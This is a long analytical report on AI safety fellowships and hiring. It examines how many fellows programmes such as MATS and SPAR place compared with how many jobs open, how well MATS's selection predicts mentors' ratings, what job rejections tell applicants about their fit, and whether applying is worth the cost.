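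Kairos used a stricter test, searching its records for people who now had full-time jobs at organisations it considered central to AI safety. Staff checked each case and counted about 80, a total Kairos calls conservative. But SPAR alone expected to admit more than 500 people in its latest round, so even a much higher total would leave most participants unaccounted for.

### What alumni would have done anyway

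Thomas-Walters argues that placing a fellow in a job adds to the field only if the fellow would not have joined the field otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows get jobs, but half of those 80 would have joined the field anyway. If employers could have filled three-quarters of the other 40 posts with someone just as good, the programme has added ten people's work.

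Nobody has measured either share, but fellows have described their alternatives. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done without it, 24 per cent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21 per cent a job at a technology company outside alignment. In another MATS survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this committed would probably have found another way into the field.

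Kidd answered that MATS exists mainly to speed up careers, and deliberately picks people who are likely to succeed. The 2024 survey provides some evidence of faster work. MATS reported that 10 per cent of alumni thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Getting a researcher into a job six months early adds six months of work rather than a whole career, though that can still be valuable.

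Fellows who start organisations could matter more than any of these placements. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, said it would not exist without MATS. Apollo had about 19 technical staff by 2025, so if he is right, his fellowship did more for the job market than one that helped one person fill an existing vacancy.

Fellowships may also help employers recognise good people, even when they don't change how many there are. In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills. Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The last three mainly help a capable person get noticed. One reader of the audit pointed out that making capable people easier to spot saves employers time and effort in hiring, a benefit not included in a count of extra researchers.

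Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed. The two groups should be about equally good, so if more of one group later work in AI safety, the difference would mostly reflect the programme. Programmes already have the application scores, and most of the outcomes can be found on public profiles. With 60 people in each group and about half of them working in the field, the margin of error would be around 18 percentage points. Programmes would need to pool their data to get 600 people in each group, which would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

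Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that its camps exist mostly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a job without help, but neither had data on this.

Other readers wanted a stronger test that would choose among good applicants by lottery. Kidd thought that would waste the time of mentors, who volunteer and choose their own fellows. His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants.

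### More fellows than openings

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* estimates, partly by projecting from older data, that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. By comparison, the whole field has about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff. If it grew by 21 per cent a year, the rate for technical staff, or by 24 per cent, the rate for technical organisations, it would add about 230 to 265 posts in a year.

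Some people also leave and need replacing. If a tenth of the workforce left each year, that would add 110 openings, for a total of 340 to 375. There would then be five to seven fellows for every opening, including openings for senior staff. For 80 per cent of the fellows to get posts, the field would need 1,600 to 2,000 openings, far more than the total number of people counted as working in it.

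The headcount missed many people at AI companies and universities, so the real number of openings is probably higher. The article about generalists itself refers to a few thousand researchers. The 80,000 Hours job board carries about 120 AI-related postings a month, or more than 1,400 a year, although these include security, policy and senior jobs that few new fellows could do. The table applies the same growth and turnover to a larger assumed field.

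| Size of the field | New posts in a year | Replacements | Openings per 100 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 231–264 | 110 | 15–17 |
| 2,000 | 420–480 | 200 | 28–30 |
| 3,000 | 630–720 | 300 | 41–45 |

The last column assumes 2,250 fellows. Even a field of 3,000 could not employ half of them.

Some of those fellows are not looking for a job. SPAR allows part-time work, so many of its participants presumably already have a job or are finishing a degree. Others go on to more training. Clay found that 21.5 per cent of the people in his data had done at least one other fellowship, and 11 per cent had done one afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 20 per cent for ERA, which seems to work partly as preparation for other fellowships, and 7 per cent for MATS. Someone who completes two fellowships in a year may appear twice in the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500.

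Extensions delay the search for a job. After MATS's summer 2025 programme, 75 of the 98 fellows continued for another six months. Pivotal recently accepted about 90 per cent of applications for its extensions, which last up to six months. Fellows work on AI safety during an extension, but when the funding ends, they compete for jobs with the next cohort.

MATS's figure of 80 per cent can still be right, because it describes people who faced much less competition. Probably no more than about 350 people had finished MATS before 2025. If 80 per cent stayed in the field, that is at most about 280 people over three years, while the counted field grew by about 700. MATS is also one of the best-known fellowships, so employers may prefer its alumni. The class of 2026 is several times larger, comes from many programmes and has had little time to find work, so its members have no good reason to expect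 an 80 per cent chance of a job.

Kairos is more optimistic. It once thought that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start doing useful work, and now estimates five to nine months. But for SPAR, "most promising" might mean the top tenth, and even if they find posts within months, the other participants may not. The estimate is also shorter partly because some people drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Kairos had reason to present its results favourably, since it had just raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving and was recruiting.

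### Policy fellowships and government jobs

Policy has its own fellowships, and many policy jobs are in government. One reviewer of the field's hiring needs found roughly 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. Some, such as GovAI's, also count towards the 2,000 to 2,500. The 80,000 Hours job board has carried about 300 postings a year for people with policy skills, compared with about 520 for people with research skills. The gap between fellows and openings may therefore be smaller in policy, though many of these postings are for experienced people.

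Policy fellowships are no easier to get. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 17 of the 445 applicants who chose the policy and strategy track received offers (3.8 per cent), compared with 6.4 per cent for the track on experiments with AI models. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of those 17 may have been accepted for other work.

Rules on location, citizenship and security clearance prevent many policy fellows from applying for some of the jobs their training covers. Some government posts also require a degree in law or policy. A foreign student could do well on a fellowship in Washington and still be ineligible for most government jobs there.

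Government openings also depend heavily on one employer. The UK AI Security Institute placed more than half of the board's public-sector postings, which leaves about 57 a year for someone who cannot work in Britain. The United States has also closed its Presidential Management Fellowship.

Some programmes place people directly in policy work, including the Horizon fellowship in the United States and Talos, which concentrates on European policy. A placement gives fellows the government experience that AI governance employers say they want. But it is temporary, and the host office may have no money for a permanent post afterwards. In Clay's data, nearly a third of Talos alumni had done another fellowship before or after Talos.

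A private donor who pays for a placement in a public office gains some influence over who advises officials. People who distrust the donor may distrust the advice, however good the fellow is. A government-funded post avoids this problem, but the fellow must first satisfy the government's hiring rules.

Outcome figures for policy fellowships can be especially hard to interpret, because some fellows have already had long careers. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a former senior US Army official who led teams making personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. If she goes on to work in AI policy, the fellowship may have helped her change direction, but she already knew how government works.

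### Why programmes train so few generalists

The few programmes for people who don't want to do research cover several professions. Tarbell trains journalists, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab support founders, and Horizon and Talos prepare people for policy. Pathfinder supports students who run university groups, but most of these students still want to become researchers. The April 2026 article on generalists estimated that Pathfinder and a few places on the Astra fellowship together led to only five to ten hires a year in field-building, such as running training programmes and events.

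Research is easier to organise as a fellowship. A mentor can give a fellow a question, and three months later the fellow has a paper or code that employers can judge. Someone who keeps an organisation running well for three months has less to show employers. MATS also treats mentors as its main clients, and most of them want help with research.

Money and status also encourage people to choose technical work over operations. Many people who run university AI safety groups study computer science and could take technical jobs, which usually pay more. Once they enter a research fellowship, they meet researchers and produce research, and few seem to move into other roles afterwards.

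Generalists who find jobs often rely on referrals instead, though some come from outside the field. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a panel discussion, gives the example of Joping Chai, who joined Apollo Research as people and operations manager after jobs at a consultancy, an online retailer and a Singapore government agency. Her case shows that an outsider can be hired without a fellowship, but not how many others tried.

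Training programmes started to add places for generalists and founders in 2026. The Generator Residency took 27 people for its first summer. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes residents who worked as chiefs of staff, recruited for METR or designed management training for the field. Two residents organised an eight-day course to introduce 15 technical professionals to policy work in Washington. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and SPAR was preparing a category for generalists.

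It is too early to know whether these programmes will lead to jobs. The Generator Residency aims to place most of its job-seeking residents within 12 months, so the first results should be available in 2027. Several residents spent the summer recruiting, advising or training other newcomers. Demand for that work depends on training programmes continuing to grow, and Coefficient Giving pays for much of that growth. If Coefficient Giving decided the field had enough trainees and cut its funding, some of the people who train them would also lose their jobs.

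### Why some places stay empty

Some fellowships leave places unfilled even though they reject most applicants. The person who had worked with ML4Good explained that a programme might have space for 25 people and receive 100 applications, but admit only the 15 applicants who meet its standard. More money or a larger building would not increase that intake.

Training programmes can also have empty places if mentors accept too few applicants. Kidd says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and that MATS cannot make a mentor work with someone they don't want. In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the stage of applying to individual mentors' groups, and the groups ranked only 189 of them as people they might take. MATS could still fill its places, with 63 people left on a waiting list, but a smaller programme with fewer good matches might not be able to.

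At least a few policy fellowships have also run below capacity. Few applicants may have met the basic requirements, such as knowing enough about both technology and government, or the programmes may have set their standards too high or had too little time to read applications carefully. The programmes could find out by following the careers of people they narrowly rejected, but none of the 17 in the audit had published such a study.

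## What a rejection tells an applicant about fit

Most applicants for AI safety jobs and fellowships are rejected, and few learn why. They have to decide whether to keep trying, partly by judging their fit, meaning how well they would do in the role. A rejection is strong evidence of poor fit only if employers can recognise people who would do well and have room for most of them.

### How well one fellowship predicts performance

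The fullest data on selection come from MATS (2026), an analysis of how MATS chose fellows over five cohorts, ending with summer 2026, which had roughly 2,200 applicants. The analysis is dated 10 May and has no named author, and MATS doesn't seem to have announced it. It almost certainly came from MATS or someone working for it, because it uses MATS's internal records, refers to "our composite" score and recommends changes to the next round. A few of its summaries do not match its own figures.

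MATS gave applicants to its seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts the same coding test, from the company CodeSignal, and the scores predicted fairly well who would get in. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports AUCs (areas under the curve) of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 for the three cohorts. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

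But among the people MATS admitted, test scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort. MATS took this as a reason to drop the test or give it less weight.

That may be too hasty, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, but the programme admits mostly high scorers, whose scores are only half as spread out as those of the whole pool. Among those admitted, the correlation falls to about 0.2. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a similar drop for the composite score of research, technical and soft skills that MATS used in summer 2026. The score predicted which applicants mentors would want with an AUC of 0.82 for the whole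 pool but only 0.68 for finalists.

Selection can even make a useful test look useless among the people admitted. Suppose 100 people apply to a programme where coding skill adds one point to performance and research skill adds two, and the programme rejects only those who have neither.

| Applicant | Number | Performance | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 25 | 3 | Yes |
| Good researcher only | 25 | 2 | Yes |
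| Good coder only | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| Good at neither | 25 | 0 | No |

Among all 100 applicants, good coders average two points and weak coders average one. Among the 75 admitted, both groups average two, because every weak coder who got in is a good researcher. Mentors therefore couldn't use a coding test to predict these fellows' performance, even though the test had helped to keep out the 25 weakest applicants.

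One way to test whether interview scores predict how people will do is to admit applicants regardless of their scores. Yale EA, a student effective altruism group, found over two years that its interview scores did not predict how involved its fellows became. One autumn it ended up admitting every interviewee, so its next analysis could include people it would normally have rejected.

MATS also tried to predict mentors' ratings from many parts of the application at once, including education, test scores and reviewers' marks for publications and motivation. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that these features explain 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The summary of the whole analysis gives the share as "at most ~25%", which is too low for two of the cohorts.

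The true share could be higher or lower. MATS seems to have used seven to nine features in the later two cohorts, with only 55 to 67 fellows. With so few people, even meaningless features would appear to explain 11 to 17 per cent of the variation. Range restriction, however, makes applications look less useful than they are.

The ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors rated fellows separately on skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together, as they would if mentors had one overall impression of each fellow. If two mentors would often disagree about the same fellow, no application form can predict their ratings well.

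MATS concludes that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to do well, but that fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Early impressions outside MATS have also proved unreliable. One senior researcher looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers and compared early and later ratings of their promise. The average barely changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

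### One rejection and ten rejections

Suppose 20 suitable people and many unsuitable ones apply for one post. If the employer recognises all 20 and picks one at random, each suitable applicant has a 95 per cent chance of rejection, and every unsuitable applicant is rejected.

By Bayes' rule, an applicant who was 50 per cent sure of being suitable should now put the chance at (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1), or about 49 per cent. After ten independent rejections from similar rounds, 0.95 becomes 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, and the chance falls to about 37 per cent. If employers sometimes pick unsuitable people by mistake, the rejections are even weaker evidence that the applicant is unsuitable.

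The result depends heavily on how many suitable people apply for each post.

| Suitable applicants per post | Belief in own fit after one rejection | After ten independent rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 10% |
| 20 | 49% | 37% |
| 50 | 49% | 45% |

A fellowship with many places may be nearer the top of the table than a single research post. If 600 of the 2,200 MATS applicants were suitable, for instance, there were about five suitable applicants for each offer. Posts outside research may also be near the top. The people who launched the Generator Residency reported that such posts often attract zero to five qualified applicants. If they are right, someone who wants to run operations should worry more about ten rejections than someone who wants to do research. But an employer that can't recognise good operations staff will reject some of them even when it is short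 of people, so those rejections may be weaker evidence of poor fit than the table suggests.

Ten rejections are also weaker evidence of poor fit when employers share the same criteria. Suppose half of all suitable applicants never get an offer because they lack something every employer looks for, such as a reference from a known safety organisation. The other half succeed in 10 per cent of their applications, so the average suitable applicant has a 5 per cent chance. After ten rejections, an applicant's estimate of the chance that they are suitable falls to about 40 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if every suitable applicant had the same 5 per cent chance each time.

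After ten rejections, a suitable applicant has a 74 per cent chance of being in the half that employers never choose. Their eleventh application has about a 1 per cent chance of success, compared with 1.9 per cent if the rejections had been independent. An applicant in this position may do better to get the missing reference than to send the same application again.

AI safety employers share some criteria. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that references from AI safety organisations were the type most closely linked to selection at MATS. The Astra fellowship lets applicants reuse their MATS references and coding scores, so one poor score or lukewarm reference could count against someone in both applications.

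Mentors at the same programme can still want different people. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the composite score with how 25 research groups, which MATS calls streams, ranked their applicants. The correlation ranged from −0.60 to 0.88 across groups. Most groups ranked ten people or fewer, so some of this spread is chance.

One applicant's results in 2026 show how much decisions can vary. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who had no machine-learning experience on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which seemed low compared with other people's scores. Astra, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and eight of nine MATS research groups rejected the applicant, but the ninth group, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer.

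### Early and late rejections

Applicants can learn more about their fit from the stage at which they were rejected than from the rejection itself. In the invented hiring round, 30 of the 630 applicants would have done the job well. The table shows what a rejection would mean at each stage, assuming the employer picks one of the 25 finalists at random.

| Stage of rejection | Would have done well | Would not | Chance that a rejected person would have done well |
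|---|---|---|---|
| Quick read | 10 | 540 | 2% |
| Work test | 4 | 51 | 7% |
| Final choice | about 15 | about 9 | 64% |

The average applicant started with a 5 per cent chance of being good. Someone who fails the work test is still slightly more promising than the average applicant was, and a losing finalist is far more promising. An applicant who reaches the final stage several times should usually become more confident of their fit, even without an offer.

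Real hiring rounds narrow in a similar way. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs events and supports local groups for the effective altruism movement, published figures for 12 vacancies it advertised in 2021 and early 2022. For one product manager post, 52 people applied, 28 had a first interview, 20 did a trial task, seven had a later interview and two did a work trial, so the person rejected at the end had got further than 50 other applicants.

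A previous rejection doesn't seem to count for much against people who apply to MATS again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that at least one research group ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants in summer 2026, compared with 6.2 per cent of newcomers. Among finalists in the track on experiments with AI models, the figures were 25.9 and 14.6 per cent. This doesn't show that reapplying helps everyone, because people who came close the first time are probably more likely to return, and others may return only once they have improved their CVs. MATS recorded who was returning but not how far they had got before.

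### What applicants conclude

Applicants often take rejections harder than this reasoning justifies. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous writer described applying for 20 jobs at effective altruism organisations without getting an offer. Some of the organisations worked on AI, though most of the jobs were not in AI safety. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The hours listed for the applications add up to about 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. Searching for jobs and looking into visas might have doubled that.

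The writer's list of applications suggests that their rejections could have been bad luck rather than a lack of ability. They felt the movement was telling them "we meant capable people. Not you", though they admitted that nobody had literally said this. But they seem to have reached the final stage in five applications. If each final had three equally good candidates, a strong applicant would lose all five about 13 per cent of the time, and with hundreds of people applying, that will happen to some good ones.

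Another applicant replied with records from 2018. They had spent at least 101 hours on specific applications, and between 10 and 50 per cent of their available savings on a trip from Germany to San Francisco for career advice. They won a place on an Oxford research programme after spending 30 hours applying. The first writer had spent 50 hours applying to the same programme and was rejected after the second work test.

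In 2024, a professional who had applied unsuccessfully for 17 jobs at effective altruism organisations published a larger set of accounts. She surveyed 91 job seekers in fields that included AI safety, and interviewed 19 of them. Of the 84 who described how they felt about the search, 75 mentioned negative feelings such as stress or hopelessness. She recruited them through online groups and careers services, where people who had found jobs quickly were less likely to see the survey. The figures therefore describe people who were still looking, and they can't show how often good applicants fail.

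Most of her interviewees complained that hiring decisions were opaque. Employers who did give feedback tended to praise candidates, which left the candidates unsure what to improve. She had received one useful comment, when a charity incubator told her she had not been creative enough in her final interview. She stopped trying to found a charity and concentrated on finding a job, which she thinks helped her get hired sooner.

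Some people give up on AI safety after very little evidence that they are a poor fit. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports that a few left the field after two training programmes rejected them, and that others became afraid to apply anywhere after one bad conversation with a senior researcher. The post advises people to take rejections less seriously and try more things. That advice is sensible after one or two rejections, or a rejection in a final round, but weaker for someone who has failed at the first stage many times and may lack a skill the work requires.

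Administrative mistakes can mislead applicants too. SPAR, the remote research programme, emailed one person who applied to several fellowships in 2025 to reject them from every project. Two mentors who had interviewed the applicant were surprised and got in touch. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and the applicant joined the programme. The same person scored 600 out of 600 on the MATS coding test but got no offer from MATS, while Astra and ERA both made offers.

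### What rejection letters leave out

Applicants usually know which stage they reached but often can't tell whether they narrowly missed. In 2026, someone who had received several rejections collected rejection letters from about 20 AI safety organisations and programmes. Almost all advised people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact's courses, which doesn't much help applicants who have already taken them. A few letters were just a couple of sentences long.

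Other organisations tell rejected applicants more. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one for people who narrowly missed and one that invites people with too much experience to teach. SPAR writes separately to rejected applicants in its top tenth. Constellation, which runs Astra, describes what made successful applicants stand out. One applicant who reached the third stage at MATS got detailed comments on their work test, though AI had written much of them.

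Giving feedback takes time, and in some countries it carries a legal risk, since a careless explanation could suggest unlawful discrimination. Some employers may also have no reason to give except that they had several good finalists and had to choose one. Telling the rejected finalists this would still help, because they could then stop looking for a fault to correct.

### Who drops out before anyone judges them

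Long applications are hardest for people with little money or free time. Only four of the 20 application processes in the 2019 account included any pay for the applicant's work. One job seeker interviewed for the 2024 study had no reliable computer or internet connection at home and could apply only from work. Several others were running out of savings.

It is hard to say how common this is. In the survey, five people named lack of time as a barrier and four named salary, compared with 19 who needed to change fields and 13 who mentioned competition. But people who had already stopped searching because of time or money would have had little reason to answer.

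Relocation and short contracts probably deter others. MATS's *Autumn 2026* advertises ten weeks in Berkeley or London, with a chance to apply for a further 6 to 12 months. MATS paid for travel and housing in summer 2026, and roughly half of its fellows are international. But people with permanent jobs or young children would find it harder to leave for ten weeks with no guarantee of an extension. The applicant who joined the OpenAI group had only a few days to accept, then had to cancel housing in Pittsburgh and give up a place on a master's course.

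The best data on who passes selection cover gender. Across the four cohorts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 8.2 per cent of men and 7.8 per cent of women met the standard for admission. Women did slightly better than men in two cohorts and slightly worse in the other two. The data on race were too sparse to support a conclusion. There are no comparable figures for income, age or family responsibilities, and no selection data can include people who decided not to apply.

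Selection can also change what applicants say they care about. In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking matched a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* presents this as a way to check whether people are working on AI safety for the right reasons, and MATS recommended keeping it. But applicants would lose points for disagreeing with the list, even for good reasons, and could gain points by giving the ranking they think MATS wants instead of their own.

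The applicant who joined the OpenAI group had also written about 1,000 words for a group at Meta whose work did not excite them, and later regretted the time it took. They advised others to think about what an interviewer hopes to get from the conversation, and had prepared their own presentation that way. This is ordinary interview advice, but in a field with few funders and mentors it may lead many people to propose similar research. If so, a rejection is weak evidence of how well they would do on a subject they had chosen themselves.

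### Whether to apply anyway

Many programmes tell people to apply even if they doubt their chances. One fellowship, which estimates that it accepts about 3.5 per cent of applicants, published a calculator to test this advice. It works out the expected value of an application roughly as follows:

expected value = p × (stipend + other benefits − income given up) + £10 − hours × value of an hour

Here p is the chance of getting in, and the £10 is the value of what the applicant learns from applying. The other benefits include useful contacts, a stronger CV and the good the applicant expects to do.

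In the fellowship's first example, a student has a 2 per cent chance of getting a place, values an hour at £20 and takes four hours to apply. The stipend is £7,500, the other benefits are worth £8,000 and the student would give up £3,000 in earnings. The gain from a place is therefore £12,500, and the application is worth 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180. A professional with a 10 per cent chance values an hour at £60 and the other benefits at £10,000, and would give up £16,000 in earnings. A three-hour application is worth −£20 to the professional, but a two-hour one is worth £40.

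The answer depends heavily on benefits that applicants have to guess. If the professional counted only money, no chance of success would be high enough to justify applying. The fellowship also gains from having more applicants, and its closing advice leans toward applying. The fellowship tells people who get a negative answer to apply if the answer feels wrong, and people who get a positive answer but feel unsure to trust the numbers.

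Longer applications can change the result. For summer 2026, MATS estimated that its general application would take one to two hours. The applicant who joined the OpenAI group in the following round spent 35 to 40 hours, including 20 to 25 on essays for individual research groups and ten preparing for an interview. Suppose the student spends two hours on the first stage, then has a 40 per cent chance of reaching a second stage that takes 26 hours and a 10 per cent chance of reaching an interview that takes another ten. The student would roughly break even, with an expected cost of £268 and an expected gain of £260. Most of the cost comes after the first stage, so the student could complete that stage and reconsider if invited to continue.

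A reader discouraged by low acceptance rates argued, among other objections to the calculator, that an average can hide large differences between applicants. If a tenth of applicants each have an 18 per cent chance of acceptance and the rest about 0.2 per cent, the average is still 2 per cent. For someone in the larger group with the student's other figures, applying is worth about −£45. The fellowship accepts that people find it hard to estimate their own chances, and suggests that they compare themselves with past fellows.

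The reader also pointed out that for someone already sending as many applications as they can manage, applying to the fellowship means giving up another application. Those hours may be better spent applying to a less selective programme, because applicants learn more from an interview than from hearing nothing. The fellowship replied that most people don't spend all their time applying, which is probably true of students but less so of people who are out of work.

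The most personal objection was that repeated rejection is demoralising. The fellowship suggested that people who hate applying should put a higher value on their time, perhaps £200 an hour. At that rate the student's application would be worth −£540. But this only accounts for the time spent applying, and much of the distress comes from the rejection itself. With a 98 per cent chance of rejection, the student should not apply if they would pay more than about £184 to avoid one. Someone who has already had ten rejections may well be willing to pay that much to avoid another.

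People who do apply still have to decide how many research groups to choose. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that 19 per cent of applicants who chose three to five groups were ranked by at least one, compared with 30 per cent of those who chose 16 to 20. MATS attributes most of the difference to stronger candidates applying more widely and calls the remaining effect small. But its statistical model gives the number of groups more weight than the composite score (0.28 against 0.19), so applying widely may help more than MATS suggests.

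Applying to 18 groups instead of four would also take 35 more hours, at about two and a half hours per group, for a gain of at most 11 percentage points. The applicant who joined the OpenAI group recommends choosing three to five groups and writing better essays for each.
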